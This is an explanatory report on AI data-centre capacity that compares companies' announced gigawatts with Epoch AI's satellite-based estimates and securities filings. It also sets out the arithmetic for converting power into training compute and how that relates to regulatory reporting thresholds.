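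Companies have kept announcing new projects despite the slow progress. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals in the first half of 2026, each for more than 100 megawatts. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 per cent.

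Interconnection requests can exceed construction by far more than announcements do. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, has a queue of about 474 gigawatts of requests from large electricity users. That is more than five times the grid's record peak demand as of the end of 2025, which was about 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023. It is also 24 times the combined facility power of the 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's worldwide database.

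These comparisons somewhat overstate the mismatch between the queue and current construction, because the requests cover many years of possible growth and some come from users other than AI companies. But a developer choosing between five sites may file five requests and build on one, and each request adds its full size to the total. The queue helps grid planners decide which applicants to question, but it is not a forecast of data-centre capacity in Texas or elsewhere.

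### Why the headline figures cannot be added up

Some announcements give facility power and others give IT power. Epoch AI's 96 sites have 19.6 gigawatts of facility power and 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Their average consumption is lower than their facility power because machines sit idle or need maintenance. At the 60 to 80 per cent of facility power that Epoch AI considers typical, the sites would draw about 12 to 16 gigawatts.

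At Abilene, Crusoe planned a campus with 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, and Epoch AI puts the site's energised IT power at 824 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that sites not run by the largest cloud companies need about 1.4 times their IT power at peak, which would make Abilene's facility power about 1.15 gigawatts. On that assumption, almost all of the planned campus is already running. Comparing the 824 megawatts directly with the 1.2 gigawatts would wrongly suggest that the campus is a third short of its target.

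Forecasts of national demand have the same problem. Anthropic's report cites two forecasts for the United States by 2028. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, forecasts 56 gigawatts, counting only IT power for AI, while Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecasts 74 to 132 gigawatts for data centres of every kind. The forecasts therefore differ partly because they measure different things.

Headlines also tend to give a project's final size, which may depend on later phases that no one has financed. Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026), a rough public census, lists 55 American campuses planned at one gigawatt or more. Their planned capacity averages about 2.5 gigawatts, roughly twice the facility power of the largest site now operating. Keenable warns against treating the total as demand that will arrive soon. Plans can also shrink. Epoch AI noted that Crusoe cut its Goodnight project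 in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

Several companies can announce the same capacity. A developer counts the building, a cloud company counts the capacity it sells, an AI company counts what it rents, a chip supplier counts the hardware it will deliver, and a utility counts the connection. Each figure may be accurate, but adding them could count the same gigawatt five times.

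#### OpenAI's overlapping announcements

OpenAI made most of its largest announcements within a few weeks in 2025. In September, it announced a letter of intent with Nvidia to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In October, it announced an agreement with AMD for 6 gigawatts of chips. A week later, it announced plans with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. OpenAI was also working towards 10 gigawatts of data centres under Stargate, its building programme with Oracle and SoftBank.

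The four figures add up to 36 gigawatts, but that total may count some capacity twice, because three of the figures are for chips and the fourth, Stargate, is for buildings to put chips in. OpenAI's plans would total 26 gigawatts, the sum of the three chip deals, if every Stargate building were filled with chips from those deals, and 36 if Stargate used only other chips. The announcements did not assign the chips to particular sites, so readers could not work out the true figure within this range.

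Abilene counted towards Stargate's 10 gigawatts, but its first chips probably did not count towards Nvidia's. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, describes a plan for 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips there. The first gigawatt under the Nvidia letter was to use a later generation, called Vera Rubin.

The deals also differed in how firmly they bound the companies. OpenAI had a definitive agreement with AMD, a term sheet with Broadcom for the racks and a letter of intent with Nvidia. Nvidia warned investors in its next quarterly report that the two companies might never reach a definitive agreement. All three announcements put the first deliveries in the second half of 2026, and those for Nvidia and AMD each specified a first phase of one gigawatt. The Nvidia letter alone covered more than five times the 1.9 gigawatts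 that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

#### Anthropic's chain of suppliers

Anthropic's expansion involves even more companies. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) compiled Anthropic's deals and estimated that its capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. 22V acknowledged that the timing in its estimate could be imprecise.

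According to the investment site InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to provide up to 5 gigawatts, and Google and Broadcom agreed the same month to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, from 2027. Forkast reports a separate 2-gigawatt agreement with AMD. In September, Broadcom told investors that it expected demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. It is unclear from the 22V account whether the 10 gigawatts include the previous year's 5, or how much of either figure was already in the April deal. Broadcom's total supply by the end of 2028 could therefore range from 10 gigawatts to more than 18.

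Some of Anthropic's capacity is also at sites associated with another company. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 in Memphis as owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), but used by Anthropic. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic was renting capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, while SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. Crediting all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI and then adding the capacity Anthropic rents there would count that capacity twice.

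### The largest plans beside what is running

The table compares companies' declared plans with Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites. The last two columns give IT power. A dash in the second column means the table lists the company's plans only by site. Three of the very large planned sites have no separate figure for energised power, but the fifth-largest operating site in Epoch AI's data has 473 megawatts, so each must have less than that.

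| Company | Declared programme or contracts | Largest planned site and projected IT power | Energised IT power, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 GW for Stargate; 26 GW in chip deals, partly overlapping | Stargate New Mexico: 1,750 MW in 2028 | Abilene: 824 MW; New Mexico: under 473 MW |
| Anthropic | Over 30 GW by 2030, by analysts' addition | New Carlisle, Indiana: 1,925 MW in 2028 | New Carlisle: 1,037 MW |
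| Amazon | Up to 5 GW for Anthropic | New Carlisle (the same site) | New Carlisle (the same 1,037 MW) |
| Google | About 3.5 GW of TPUs for Anthropic, with Broadcom | None among the five largest | Pryor (North), Oklahoma: under 473 MW |
| Microsoft | – | Fairwater Wisconsin: 2,263 MW in 2028 | Fairwater Atlanta: 636 MW; Wisconsin: under 473 MW |
| Meta | More than 2 GW at Hyperion, Louisiana | Hyperion: 1,632 MW in 2028 | Hyperion: under 473 MW |
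| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | – | Colossus 2: 1,531 MW in 2027 | Colossus 2: 946 MW |
| DayOne (Malaysia) | – | – | Nusajaya: 473 MW |
| Huawei (China) | – | Horinger: 351 MW | Horinger: 170 MW |

The five largest planned sites would together have about 9.1 gigawatts of IT power by 2028, less than the capacity in Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI alone. The comparison is imperfect because companies also spread capacity over many smaller sites, and Epoch AI leaves out projects that have not started construction. Still, reaching the largest declared totals would require a great many sites that do not yet exist.

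Meta's two figures are more consistent than they look. Epoch AI assumes that the largest cloud companies need about 1.2 times their IT power at peak. At that ratio, Hyperion's 1,632 megawatts of IT power would require nearly two gigawatts for the whole facility.

Huawei's Horinger site is small by American standards. In November, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's current power from 184 to 170 megawatts and raised its projection from 346 to 351, according to *AI data centers updates*, its log of database changes. China may have other sites that outsiders have not found, so the table is weak evidence about the country's total capacity.

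### How outsiders check

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, company statements, databases and satellite images. It then distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses by looking for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A series of images shows when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and installed the cooling equipment.

The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of power. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling system has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

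IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. This estimate almost exactly matched the figure implied by the water flow in a permit.

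When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses a more reliable method:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power covers each chip's share of its whole server's power, and the factor of 1.14 adds the other computing equipment on the site. Epoch AI compares the two methods with each other and with documents where it can. Figures from six sources for the facility power of each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

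Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Its estimate of 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 therefore has a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. New Carlisle's range is about 740 to 1,450. These ranges overlap too much to be sure which site is larger, although Epoch AI may know more about these famous sites than about a typical one.

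The largest errors come from misidentified equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, and its cooling model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch AI recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

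Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent in September, when the database had 86 sites. The database therefore omits roughly half of that capacity, including many sites below 100 megawatts. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, so its total for a single company or another country could be much too low.

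Satellite images cannot show whether a building's chips are training models or answering customers' questions, or how tenants divide those chips. The contracts that set out this division are often secret. The type of chip usually has to be inferred too. Epoch AI does this by looking at which chips the owner was buying at the time and assuming that they took about three months to go into use.

Other trackers could provide a check on Epoch AI, but much of their work is not public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies, and that Epoch AI publishes its calculations but not detailed instructions for interpreting the images. The two trackers have disagreed about which site would reach one gigawatt first. According to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch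 AI chose New Carlisle, which SemiAnalysis ranked fourth. Open data on power would help settle such disagreements. For now, independent estimates are much better at showing that a site exists than at determining its exact size.

### What securities filings disclose

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, but it can submit a draft confidentially and publish it later. OpenAI had filed confidentially by the autumn of 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would not go public that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no OpenAI prospectus to compare with the company's announcements.

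Anthropic's original S-1, published on 26 October 2026, describes its major computing contracts in dollars and years but not in gigawatts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that the filing also leaves the total commitment blank. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and reached $782 billion to $807 billion.

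The amended filing puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that total, $69.8 billion, or less than 8 per cent, is due within 12 months.

Dollar figures are harder to interpret than gigawatts in some ways, but the filing shows much more clearly than a press release which promises are binding. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between 2026 and 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Its SpaceXAI deals have a larger headline figure, up to $120.5 billion, but they are less certain because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

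The amended filing also identifies $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that someone can terminate. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. The rest depends on events further ahead, much like the later phases of a declared campus.

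Converting these sums into power mainly shows how loose the headline figures are. Dividing the Amazon deal's minimum payment of $110 billion by its maximum of 5 gigawatts gives $22 billion per gigawatt over ten years. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion, before electricity bills. Amazon may pay less because it designs its own chips, but a more likely explanation for the gap is that the minimum payment doesn't cover the full 5 gigawatts, which Anthropic might not take.

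The accounts also show why a regulator could not measure an AI company's capacity from the property it owns. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

Anthropic will still depend on leases as it takes more control of its infrastructure. Forlini reports that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. Its rent will total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Its partners will still hold many of the documents that show how much power each site can draw.

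Those partners' filings sometimes contain the missing details. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts to Anthropic at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A reader could not work out the location, power or schedule from Anthropic's dollar totals. SpaceX's prospectus revealed its first contract with Anthropic in May, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the contract's value from the monthly fee of $1.25 billion.

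Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to their own investors, and a contract that is vital to one party may be minor to the other. Cape Fear Advisors found a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave, a cloud company, in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings. Private suppliers may publish nothing. Anyone assembling a complete account would have to combine filings from landlords, chip makers, cloud companies and lenders, then work out which filings described the same machines.

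## Converting between gigawatts and training compute

Even if a company builds every gigawatt it declares, converting that capacity to training compute requires more information. Power limits how many chips a site can run, the chips determine its speed, and the speed and length of a training run determine the training compute. Researchers already estimate training compute for models whose developers don't publish it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two approaches, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware. The conversion from power extends the hardware approach.

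### Estimating compute from the model

A language model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, explains the factor of six. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the developer goes through the data more than once, each pass counts towards the total.

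Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's threshold but about a third of the American states' threshold.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should use the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. Using the full trillion by mistake would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high. That error would place the model above the EU's threshold and close to the states' threshold, when it is actually below both.

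The formula is also only an approximation. In Epoch AI's worked example of the original Transformer, a small language model from 2017, counting the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18, while the formula gives about 9.5 × 10^18, based on 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens. Most of the excess comes from tables of word representations, which hold nearly 30 per cent of this model's parameters. The model looks these up without multiplying by them. The tables make up a much smaller share of a very large model. The formula underestimates the operations needed for long documents, because comparing each token with the others takes more operations as the text gets longer, while the number of parameters stays the same.

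Leaving out reinforcement learning can cause a much larger error. In this stage, the model generates attempts at a task, using about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them, using about six. If the illustrative 400-billion-parameter model generated five trillion tokens and trained on all of them, this stage would add 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or 44 per cent of the compute used to pre-train it on 15 trillion tokens.

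In 2024, Heim and Koessler could reasonably treat the compute used after pre-training as minor. They estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and up to 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Those percentages are no longer a safe guide because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists fine-tuning compute separately in its database, so its main figure for a model can be lower than the total under the state laws, which add the stages together.

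### Estimating compute from the hardware

The second method does not require any knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × maximum FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

xAI's Grok 3 is a useful example because the company disclosed more about its hardware than most. According to EPRI, xAI used at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and may have trained the model for around 120 days, or 10.4 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

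100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (1.04 × 10^7) ≈ 4.1 × 10^26 operations

EPRI gives roughly 4 × 10^26. This agreement only weakly supports the figure, because both estimates are probably based on the same facts about the hardware.

Utilisation is usually the least certain input. EPRI puts it at 30 to 40 per cent for most large training runs, and Epoch AI at 30 to 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, Grok 3's total would fall to 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it has enough information.

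The number format can matter more, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. EPRI wrote in August 2025 that developers had trained most recent models in 16-bit precision, but by December 2026 Epoch AI believed that most frontier training runs used 8-bit numbers. Developers may not get the full doubling. EPRI warns that lower precision can reduce utilisation or make training less effective. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's cluster was equivalent to 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10^26 operations would take that cluster about 145 days in 16-bit arithmetic and 73 days in 8-bit.

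Chip specifications can also overstate training speed. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the headline figure by skipping some calculations, but most training doesn't use it. The largest 8-bit figure for an H100 is 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second, four times the speed for ordinary 16-bit training.

Published estimates of training compute can be much less certain than their precision suggests. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, whose 90 per cent confidence ranges extend by a factor of about 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the least certain grade. In that grade, an estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations would have a range of about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, which includes both the EU and the state thresholds.

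When neither a model's design nor its hardware is public, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Researchers can't use these estimates to test whether compute predicts ability, because the method already assumes that it does.

### From chips to gigawatts

The hardware method needs a number of chips, which a power figure can supply:

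chips = facility power ÷ facility power per chip

Facility power per chip includes the chip's own power and its share of the power used by everything else on the site. In the dataset of about 500 systems compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and the closely related H200s, and required about 300 megawatts. Its maximum speed was 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, twice the level at which the 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report a cluster. That is about 1.5 kilowatts and 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

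One gigawatt of facility power would therefore support:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 667,000 chips

At 40 per cent utilisation, these would perform about 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 10.4 hours and the states' threshold of 10^26 in about 4.3 days. In 90 days they could perform about 2.1 × 10^27 operations, roughly 20 times the states' threshold. These figures are calculated from rounded inputs and do not describe an actual training run.

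The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip deserves the most scrutiny. Pilz and colleagues estimated power for most of their systems from the number of chips. They multiplied the H100's 700-watt power rating by 2.03 for other computing equipment and by 1.10 for cooling and losses, which gives 1.56 kilowatts per chip and 313 megawatts for Colossus. Their 300 megawatts may therefore be a rounded calculation rather than a separate measurement. EPRI reports that xAI's site drew 150 megawatts when it had 100,000 H100s, which gives the figure some support from outside that calculation.

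Epoch AI has since used other multipliers. The *Estimation* guide for its database of GPU clusters lowers the 2.03 to 1.82, which reduces the result to 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Epoch AI's method for the sites it tracks by satellite makes larger allowances for networking and cooling, so the result is higher, at about 1.7 kilowatts at a large cloud company's site and 2.0 elsewhere. A gigawatt could therefore power anywhere from 490,000 to 710,000 H100s. At 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, they would take between 3.2 and 7.9 days to reach 10^26 operations, even with the same chip and number format.

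The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip applies to facility power at full capacity, so dividing a site's IT power or average consumption by it would undercount the chips.

Using half the megawatts for twice as long gives the same number of operations. With Colossus's chips at 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations require 104 gigawatt-hours of capacity, such as 48 megawatts for 90 days or a gigawatt for 4.3 days. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers use about 70 per cent of their rated power on average, so metered electricity use might be about 73 gigawatt-hours. The EU's AI Office could compare such a figure with a developer's reported energy use, if the developer had measured it.

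### A ceiling on compute and a floor on capacity

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 10^26 operations over 90 days. That is an average of about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, which at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 32,000 H100s and about 48 megawatts. The developer might have had exactly that much capacity, or it might have had five gigawatts and used the rest for other things, so the model's training compute gives only a minimum for the developer's capacity.

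Grok 3 shows how quickly a site's power capacity can outgrow the minimum implied by a model's training compute. Its 4 × 10^26 operations over 120 days imply about 145 megawatts, close to the 150 megawatts the site drew at the time. By May 2025, three months after the model's release, xAI had reportedly doubled the site's capacity to 300 megawatts, although the finished model had not changed.

The 48-megawatt floor also depends on knowing how long the run lasted. If a regulator knows only that a model exceeded 10^26 operations, it has to allow for the longest run a developer would plausibly choose. EPRI cites research that found that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would achieve less than one that started later, with better chips and methods, and finished at the same time. A 15-month run to 10^26 operations would need under 10 megawatts of H100s. The state laws do not require developers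 to publish total compute or duration, so readers of their reports can usually infer little more than this much lower floor.

Actual capacity can be far above the floor. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, though the supercomputer and the training run did not necessarily belong to the same company. Their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity of all such systems. Adding the missing supercomputers could only widen the gap, but it could narrow if the data also left out larger training runs.

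A power figure, by contrast, puts a ceiling on training compute. A gigawatt of H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation can contribute at most about 2.1 × 10^27 operations to a model in 90 days, or about 10^28 in 15 months. Even at an unattainable 100 per cent utilisation, the 90-day limit would be 5.2 × 10^27. The actual contribution could be zero. Amazon and Anthropic planned their Indiana campus to be capable of a single enormous training run, but EPRI notes that Amazon might use it for smaller models or inference if training at that scale proves unnecessary.

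A developer can train a model with more compute than one site's power capacity would allow by using several sites. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across data centres in several metropolitan areas, according to EPRI, so counting the power at only one of them would have missed part of the run. A regulator would need to count all the capacity the developer could use, including what it rents.

Even so, a ceiling on compute can sometimes rule out that a developer has crossed a threshold. A developer with only 10 megawatts of H100s would need more than 14 months to reach 10^26 operations. If it had bought those chips six months ago and had no other computing, a regulator could be fairly confident that it had not trained a model above the states' threshold. The same calculation rules out almost nothing for a developer with a gigawatt.

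### The same gigawatt with different chips

The H100 is no longer a good stand-in for the chips that companies are installing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen below a tenth by January, while the newer B300 brought in most of that revenue.

The Abilene site provides a conversion factor for Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B300. The site is planned to have 400,000 Blackwell chips and 1.2 gigawatts of power, or 3 kilowatts per chip, twice the figure for Colossus. Epoch AI estimates its speed at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. This estimate almost certainly assumes 8-bit arithmetic, because EPRI's figures imply about 2.3 × 10^15 for a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, in 16-bit arithmetic, the basis for the H100's 10^15. Epoch AI also estimates that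 the site would be more than 250 times as fast as the cluster used to train GPT-4, but it uses a 16-bit speed for that cluster. With 16-bit speeds for both, the ratio would be about 120.

At 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a gigawatt of Abilene's chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 1.7 days, and a gigawatt of H100s would take 2.2 days. Abilene is therefore only about 26 per cent faster, although EPRI estimates that its newer chip is around 60 per cent more efficient. The gap between those percentages probably comes from the power allowed for the buildings, because the Colossus figure adds just 10 per cent for cooling and losses. If the H100s instead needed 2.0 kilowatts each, as Epoch AI's current method implies for a similar site, they would take 3.0 days, and Abilene would be about 70 per cent faster.

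Google's TPUs can be measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has four types of TPU, which together equal 199,000 H100s and use 237 megawatts of IT power. With Epoch AI's usual 20 per cent overhead for large cloud companies, facility power would be about 284 megawatts. A gigawatt with the same mix of chips would reach 10^26 operations in 2.1 days. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts of IT power. It would then have 4.5 times the computing capacity with 1.7 times the power, and a gigawatt with that mix of chips would reach 10^26 operations in 18 hours.

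The table gives the arithmetic for one gigawatt of facility power.

| Chips and number format | Utilisation | Share of site used for the run | Time to 10^26 operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | All | 4.3 days | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | All | 5.8 days | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | A quarter | 17.4 days | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | All | 2.2 days | 4.1 × 10^27 |
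| Blackwell (Abilene), 8-bit | 40% | All | 1.7 days | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| Blackwell (Abilene), 8-bit | 30% | A quarter | 9.3 days | 9.7 × 10^26 |
| Google TPUs (Omaha, 2026), 8-bit | 40% | All | 2.1 days | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| Google TPUs (Omaha, projected for 2028), 8-bit | 40% | All | 18 hours | 1.2 × 10^28 |

The slowest case takes more than 20 times as long as the fastest. A company could narrow this range considerably with one sentence about its chips. The share of the site is harder for outsiders to estimate, since satellite images don't show it.

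A global average is a poor substitute for knowing which chips a site uses. The Decoder reported that 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide needed over 10 gigawatts, or only about 0.7 kilowatts each. Abilene needs about 1.2 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, even though its chips are relatively new. The global total probably leaves out some of the power that servers and buildings use, so applying the 0.7 figure to a site's facility power would greatly overestimate its computing capacity.

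### Why the conversion goes out of date

The power needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations has fallen quickly. EPRI reports that the cluster behind GPT-4 drew 22 megawatts, and it probably had about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. With that hardware, the run would need about 91 megawatts at 40 per cent utilisation. The figure drops to 48 megawatts with Colossus's H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 19 megawatts with Abilene's chips in 8-bit. On Epoch AI's projection for Omaha in 2028, the run would need 8.5 megawatts.

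Some of that fall will not repeat. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would alone cut the H100 figure from 48 megawatts to 24, but developers can only make that switch once. Better chips are a steadier cause. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of 16-bit operations per second that leading supercomputers performed per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 each year. Nearly all of this gain came from new chips, because cooling systems were already close to the limit of their efficiency. EPRI estimates that the energy efficiency of chips improves by 26 to 40 per cent a year.

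Suppose one law required reports from data centres above 48 megawatts and another required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For 90-day runs on H100s, the two thresholds would match at first. If the number of operations per watt then grew 1.34-fold a year, after five years a 48-megawatt site could perform 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 would need only 11 megawatts. A growing number of sites below the power threshold could therefore train models covered by the other law. Lowering the power threshold every year would keep the two equivalent, but it would also cover more and more data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

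The largest developers would also pass a threshold in operations and one in megawatts at different times. EPRI divides the annual growth factor for training compute (about 4) by those for the length of training runs (1.26) and chip efficiency (1.4). The power needed for the largest runs therefore grows by a factor of about 2.27 a year. If legislators set both thresholds at 16 times the level of today's largest run, developers would reach the operations threshold after two years and the megawatt threshold after about 3.4 years. EPRI cautions that these growth rates affect one another. For example, a company with more efficient chips may train a larger model instead of using less power.

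Forecasts that convert gigawatts into operations therefore need a date and a run length. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations. The lower figure is almost five times what a gigawatt of H100s could do in 90 days, but close to the result for Omaha's projected chips. The top of the range has five times the power and thirty times the compute of the bottom, so the remaining factor of six must come from other assumptions, such as the chips or the run length.

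Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours. A system may reach that speed sooner, because Epoch AI now finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with the nine-month doubling that Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems.

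The capability that a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute or power changes over time. EPRI cites an estimate that better training methods for language models cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Heim and Koessler see this as a reason to gradually lower a threshold measured in operations, but they would raise it if experience showed that models just above it posed little risk. For a threshold in megawatts, better chips matter as well as better methods. If both trends continued, the capability available from a fixed amount of power would grow as if training compute were quadrupling every year.

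## What reports about individual models leave out

Developers use their chips for many things besides the training runs that produce released models. The state laws require a public report when a developer deploys a model above the threshold, so the reports contain little about these other uses. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the other uses appear to take up much more computing than training released models does.

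### Where the computing goes

Before a developer commits to a large training run, it tests changes to the data, the model's design or the training method by training small models, and uses the results to predict what will work at full size. Each experiment uses little compute compared with the final run, but a developer can run a great many. A thousand experiments of 10^24 operations each would use 10^27 in total, ten times the states' threshold, without producing any model above it.

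Developers also train large models that they never release. SemiAnalysis, as quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, reported in late 2024 that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it in-house. Anthropic reportedly used it to write training data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to help judge that model's answers during training. Price was a plausible reason not to release Opus. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output from the previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so customers had little reason to pay for the larger model if the smaller one could be trained to do most of the same things. Bloomberg had given a less flattering account, in which Anthropic and its rivals were disappointed by their recent large training runs.

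The same method could leave a developer with very little to report under today's state laws. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private, and uses it to generate training data for a small model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The large model makes the company a frontier developer, but the company doesn't have to publish a report on a model that no third party can use. It doesn't have to publish one on the small model either, unless a regulator counts the computing used to generate the training data and this brings the total above 10^26. A large frontier developer would still have to send California and New York a confidential summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from using the large model internally.

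Reinforcement learning counts towards a released model's total, but probably only the training that went into the version the developer kept. A developer may try several sets of tasks and several ways of scoring the answers, then discard most of the resulting models. The computing used to train the discarded models, like that used for the early experiments, is unlikely to count towards any released model's total.

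Once a model is on sale, inference for customers can use a large part of the company's chips for as long as people use the model. Developers also run their own models internally as agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code or running an experiment. This is also inference, but it may produce a better way to train the next model, which can make that model more capable without adding to its training compute.

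| Use of computing | Does it count towards the states' 10^26 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Final training run of a released model | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning of that model | Yes |
| Small experiments | Probably not |
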